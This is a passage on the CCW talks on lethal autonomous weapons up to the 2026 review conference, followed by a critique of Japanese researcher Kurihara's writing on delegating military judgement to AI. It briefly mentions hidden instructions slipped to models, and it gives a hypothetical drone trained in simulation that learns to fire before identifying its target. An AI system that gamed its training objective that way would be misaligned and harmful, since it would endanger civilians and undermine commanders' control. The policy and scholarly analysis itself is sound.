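In the years after the 2019 principles, delegations discussed everything from a binding treaty to no new measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text, which In den Bosch revised from session to session.

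Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 states ready to negotiate from it at the end of 2025 and 76 by early September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Automated Decision Research had also recorded 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general.

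The text became a compromise. The ICRC observed that the GGE had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on any prohibition. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, called on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 in favour, 5 against (the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus) and 9 abstentions, including China.

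The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a draft protocol within a year. Most states backed a third proposal, for a binding protocol by 2028.

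Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of how the drafts changed on the last night, though Løvold supports a treaty and is not a neutral observer. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still tasked the GGE with negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, the text no longer included the prohibitions and used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

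The GGE now has until 2028 to write the instrument. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, under which the group had to produce only elements of an instrument, but any member can still block the recommendation.

Japan has kept its earlier position. Japan (2025) told the CCW's members that it wanted "effective rules" that balanced security and humanitarian concerns. On 7 September 2026, three days after the GGE finished, Japan's disarmament ambassador, Ichikawa Tomiko, praised the group's report and asked for further work within the CCW towards rules that could win consensus, but did not call for a binding treaty (Ichikawa, 2026). Japan was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution.

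The government wants rules that are both universal and effective, and the November conference showed how hard it is to achieve both. But Japan has accepted a weapons ban without universal membership before. It belongs to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which several major military powers have not joined, and in 2025 it held the presidency of that treaty's annual meeting. The government could reply that autonomous weapons matter more than landmines to Japan's defence, especially with fewer young people to recruit. Ichikawa mentioned the mine ban in the same speech but did not compare the two.

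## Reception in Japan and Kurihara's later views

There is hardly any trace online of the book playing a part in the Japanese debate over these rules. No newspaper or magazine reviews have turned up, nor have any reader ratings. Reviews may well exist, since newspapers often keep older ones behind paywalls, but there is no documented reception from which to judge the book's influence.

### Libraries and citations

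The National Diet Library links to copies of the book in the prefectural libraries of Ishikawa, Fukui and Aichi and in Nagoya's city library. These holdings are weak evidence of how widely it was read, because public libraries buy many cheap paperbacks of this kind.

Two Japanese papers on autonomous weapons, published in 2020 and 2021, do not cite Kurihara's book. Susumu Hasegawa's *戦争の無人化が戦争倫理にもたらす影響についての考察* ("The Effects of Unmanned Warfare on the Ethics of War", 2020) lists 16 works, including the Japanese translation of Paul Scharre's *Army of None* and a popular book by James Barrat on the dangers of AI. Hiroyuki Fujimaki's *自律型致死性兵器システムの興隆と国際政治* ("The Rise of Autonomous Weapons and International Politics", 2021) also relies on Scharre. Both authors write about war and international politics, and may have preferred a defence specialist to an engineer. Two papers are a very small sample,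 but the only citation of the book found so far is Kurihara's own, in his 2021 article.

Kurihara's distinction between automatic and autonomous machines would have helped Hasegawa, who gives C-RAM, an American system in Baghdad that shoots down incoming missiles, as an example of LAWS but later describes LAWS as weapons that do not yet exist. Fujimaki does make the distinction, saying that people choose the target of an automatic weapon and decide to attack, while an autonomous weapon picks the best action for its task. This is close to Kurihara's view, but military writers were already using both words, so the similarity does not show that Fujimaki had read Kurihara.

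The Japan Association of Translators used Kurihara's 2021 article for a Japanese-to-English translation contest, with two passages on the pages about autonomy boxed for the contestants.

### Other books on the subject

Japanese readers already had several books about robots in war. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* came out in Japanese in 2010, and CiNii, a catalogue of Japanese academic libraries, lists it in 180 libraries. In January 2018 Akira Kawasaki and Sumiko Hatakeyama published an 87-page introduction in manga form, *マンガ入門 殺人ロボットがやってくる!?* ("A Manga Introduction: Are Killer Robots Coming?"). It begins with everyday drones and ends with five problems of robot weapons. Kawasaki helped run the international campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize.

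The closest competitor was the Japanese translation of Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, which appeared in July 2019, two months before Kurihara's book. It is 574 pages, three times as long as Kurihara's, and CiNii lists 127 libraries that hold it. No comparable count was found for Kurihara's book. Fujimaki notes that Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the working group on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Scharre takes a clearer position on regulation than Kurihara did. According to civilresistance.info's *Paul Scharre*, he thinks a total ban is impossible and wants a minimum level of human involvement instead.

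The National Diet Library classes Scharre's book and the manga under military engineering, while the national catalogue and the libraries in Aichi and Nagoya class Kurihara's under artificial intelligence, so someone browsing the weapons shelf would not have come across it.

Scharre and Kurihara both make the comparison with stock market crashes. The fourth part of *Army of None* is titled "Flash War", and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre asked whether interactions between machines could escalate a war too fast for people to control. He was talking about competitors reacting to each other, not about machines on one side. Kurihara may have arrived at the comparison independently, since swarms are his field and his 2021 article does not cite Scharre.

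### The 2025 argument

Kurihara presented his material first to lawyers and later to specialists in export controls. On 11 November 2020 he gave a general talk about fears of AI, with 47 slides, to the AI subcommittee of a study group on information and communications law. Weapons were only one part of the talk. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published an article based on it in the ministry's policy journal. In a later article for the same journal, *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social Change Brought About by the Coexistence of People and AI"), Kurihara wrote that the age of tool-type AI was ending and that people would have to take care that AI did not get out of control.

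In 2025 he addressed the 40th research conference of Japan's society for security trade control (日本安全保障貿易学会), whose subject is the trade in weapons and sensitive technology. Kurihara's slides are in note form, but the argument is easy to follow:

1. Ideally, people would solve their problems by themselves or by talking to one another. In reality others will use the technology, so Japan will end up having to use it too.
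2. AI perceives faster and more accurately than people, so people should use it for sensing.
3. AI also surpasses people in analysis, reasoning and judgement, partly because it can simulate in detail what would happen under different choices. People should therefore basically use it for judgement as well. Kurihara adds that current models still make things up, and that attackers can slip them hidden instructions.
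4. If the enemy lets AI decide, the response has to be instantaneous, and a person is slower and makes more mistakes. In the end, people will leave the trigger to AI.
5. Strict control makes a system less adaptable, and the more adaptable side has the advantage on the ground. People will have no choice but to leave everything to AI and give only very abstract orders, although the AI must still explain itself to them.

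Much of this was already familiar to Japanese security scholars. Fujimaki had written of an "arms race in speed", and Hasegawa had warned that terrorists and rogue states would ignore any rules and that a total ban could upset the military balance. Both also pointed out that an autonomous drone can keep operating after the enemy jams the radio link that a remotely controlled drone depends on. Kurihara made a similar point about radio failure in 2021 but left it out in 2025. Radio failure is arguably a better reason for autonomy than speed, because it applies even where nobody has to react within a second.

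The fourth step depends on AI being both faster and better than people. In his interview, Scharre raised the harder question of what an army should do if its competitors' machines make bad decisions, but faster. Letting AI decide when to fire would then mean accepting more mistakes in exchange for speed. Kurihara avoids this dilemma by assuming that the machine's judgement is better, which is doubtful for a model that generates false information.

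The fifth step moves too quickly from the drawbacks of strict control to complete delegation. A commander could confine a drone to a certain area for one hour and let it adapt within those limits. Fujimaki preferred supervised systems because people who can step in can limit the damage when a weapon breaks down, mistakes its target or falls under an enemy's control. Kurihara himself asks on his chart of weapon types whether armies could ever use a weapon they cannot be 100 per cent sure of controlling. Commanders want weapons that obey them, which may slow the process he describes.

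A treaty is the usual remedy when both sides would be safer if humans decided when to fire, but neither dares to commit to this first. Kurihara's slides mention neither a treaty nor the UN talks, although his audience was interested in controls on technology.

### Three technical worries and a question for researchers

Kurihara lists three technical worries about autonomous AI. The first is his old one, unexpected behaviour that emerges in a swarm.

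The second, which he had touched on in 2021, is how to prevent anyone, including the machine itself, from changing the machine's goal. A fixed goal helps less if people give only abstract orders, because the machine can still choose a method its commander would have forbidden.

The third is where learning in order to win will lead. He does not elaborate, but the difficulty is fairly clear. If engineers train a drone in simulated battles that penalise it for being shot down but not for hitting the wrong vehicle, it may learn to fire before it has properly identified its target, because waiting is dangerous. It would win more often in the simulation without any change to its goal.

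Kurihara expects adaptability to decide battles, but greater adaptability makes all three worries more serious. He does not say how to solve these problems or whether armies should wait until someone solves them.

He closes by asking himself, as an academic, what dual-use research for security is and what it means to do research with dual use in mind. He answers that awareness alone changes nothing, and that researchers have to plan projects specifically with dual use in view and talk to the people concerned. He could mean that they should design their work to be hard to misuse, or that they should openly accept defence as one of its purposes. The second would be controversial in Japan, where the Science Council reaffirmed its opposition to military research in 2017.

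### A change of view or a forecast he regrets?

In 2021 Kurihara called it unspeakable for a machine to end a human life. In 2025 he expected people to hand machines the trigger. That prediction is compatible with his earlier moral judgement, and his wording in 2025 suggests that he did not welcome the outcome he predicted. The slide on complete delegation is headed "if results are everything", a condition he need not accept. When he writes that weapons on his 2019 scale have since been fielded as foreseen, he uses a verb ending (*-te shimatte iru*) that often expresses regret.

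But his recommendations changed. In 2021 he still presented killing by machines as something people should prevent. In 2025 he recommended using AI for judgement because others surely would. He did not recommend letting AI fire weapons, but by his own argument, using it for judgement leads to that. He seems to have kept his moral objection but lost much of his hope that people would act on it.

A statement from April 2026 fits this reading. Kurihara (2026), in *AI Ethics*, introduces a paperback of the same name that he edited, with chapters by 12 researchers. He writes that there were moves at the UN to ban LAWS before the invasion of Ukraine, but that armies then used them, the world saw their overwhelming advantages, and the development of AI drones is now accelerating. The talks continued after the invasion and support for binding rules grew, although his account makes it sound as if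 the war had ended the effort to ban these weapons.

### Have the weapons on his scale appeared?

Kurihara remarks that weapons have been fielded as foreseen, but he names no weapon, battle or date. The remark is true of type C, the simplest machines on his A to G scale that fire by themselves. It was hardly a forecast for those, because armies already had them when he drew up the scale. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into its target. Fujimaki cites Scharre's book for its export to countries including Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and reports that Azerbaijan used Harpies against Armenia in 2020. According to Fujimaki, no person approves the Harpy's particular target beforehand. He nevertheless classes it as semi-autonomous, and his table shows no fully autonomous weapon on land, at sea or in the air.

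Groups of such machines (type D) are a better test. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on swarms of Ukrainian drones, small groups that coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. These swarms confirm his forecast but test his warning only weakly, because three or four drones can behave in far fewer unexpected ways than 119 can.

None of these reports describes a weapon of type E, the "Terminator type", which is given only a goal and works out for itself how to reach it.

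The "overwhelming advantages" that Kurihara saw in Ukraine also may not come from autonomy. Drones are cheap and spare pilots' lives even when a person steers them all the way. If the pilot chooses a vehicle and the software only guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, the drone belongs to type B, along with homing missiles. An AI-equipped drone may therefore be very effective in battle without being a LAWS.

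### Lavender and dependence on AI

In May 2026 Kurihara wrote about weapons that people still fire, in an article titled *AIによる人の変容と安全保障についての考察* ("Thoughts on How AI Changes People, and on Security") in the *CISTEC Journal*, a periodical on export controls. He argues that labour-saving technology weakens the abilities it replaces, as cars weaken people's legs and calculators weaken their arithmetic. People still benefited, because they could do more with the technology than without it. He thinks ChatGPT is different because summarising a long document takes understanding, and people who stop practising this will need AI even more, until they leave everything to it.

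His military example is Lavender, an Israeli system that analysed data on tens of thousands of people in Gaza and listed those likely to belong to Hamas or other armed groups. He writes that people checked each name at first, but came to rely on the system and stopped checking as the lists grew and proved fairly accurate. This may have increased civilian deaths from mistaken bombing.

The journalist Yuval Abraham published the original report in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose account broadly agrees with Kurihara's. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

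Kurihara's version differs from the officers' account in two details. The officers said that a check remained, but that it took about 20 seconds and served mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Kim (2026), in *クロード、GPT、パランティアと2026年の世界戦争* ("Claude, GPT, Palantir and the World War of 2026"), repeats this and adds that Lavender gave each person a score from 1 to 100. The officers also said the army approved sweeping use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names, rather than describing a habit that developed gradually.

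Lavender is therefore an awkward example of people losing an ability through disuse, because intelligence officers cannot have forgotten within two weeks how to check a name. Their commanders decided that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable and that speed mattered more.

Lavender is not a LAWS either, because a person approved each target and other people dropped the bombs. The description governments agreed on in September 2026 would not cover it. But an officer with 20 seconds and a score can hardly judge whether the machine is right, so the human decision may be little more than a formality. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, also treats AI warfare as something already happening, whose ethics people need to reconsider.

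The problem of relying on computers for judgement is older than Kurihara suggests when he says that dependence on AI differs greatly in kind from earlier dependence on computers. Hasegawa cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 to argue that people who rely on a computer for their judgement may already have lost control, even though they formally make the decision.
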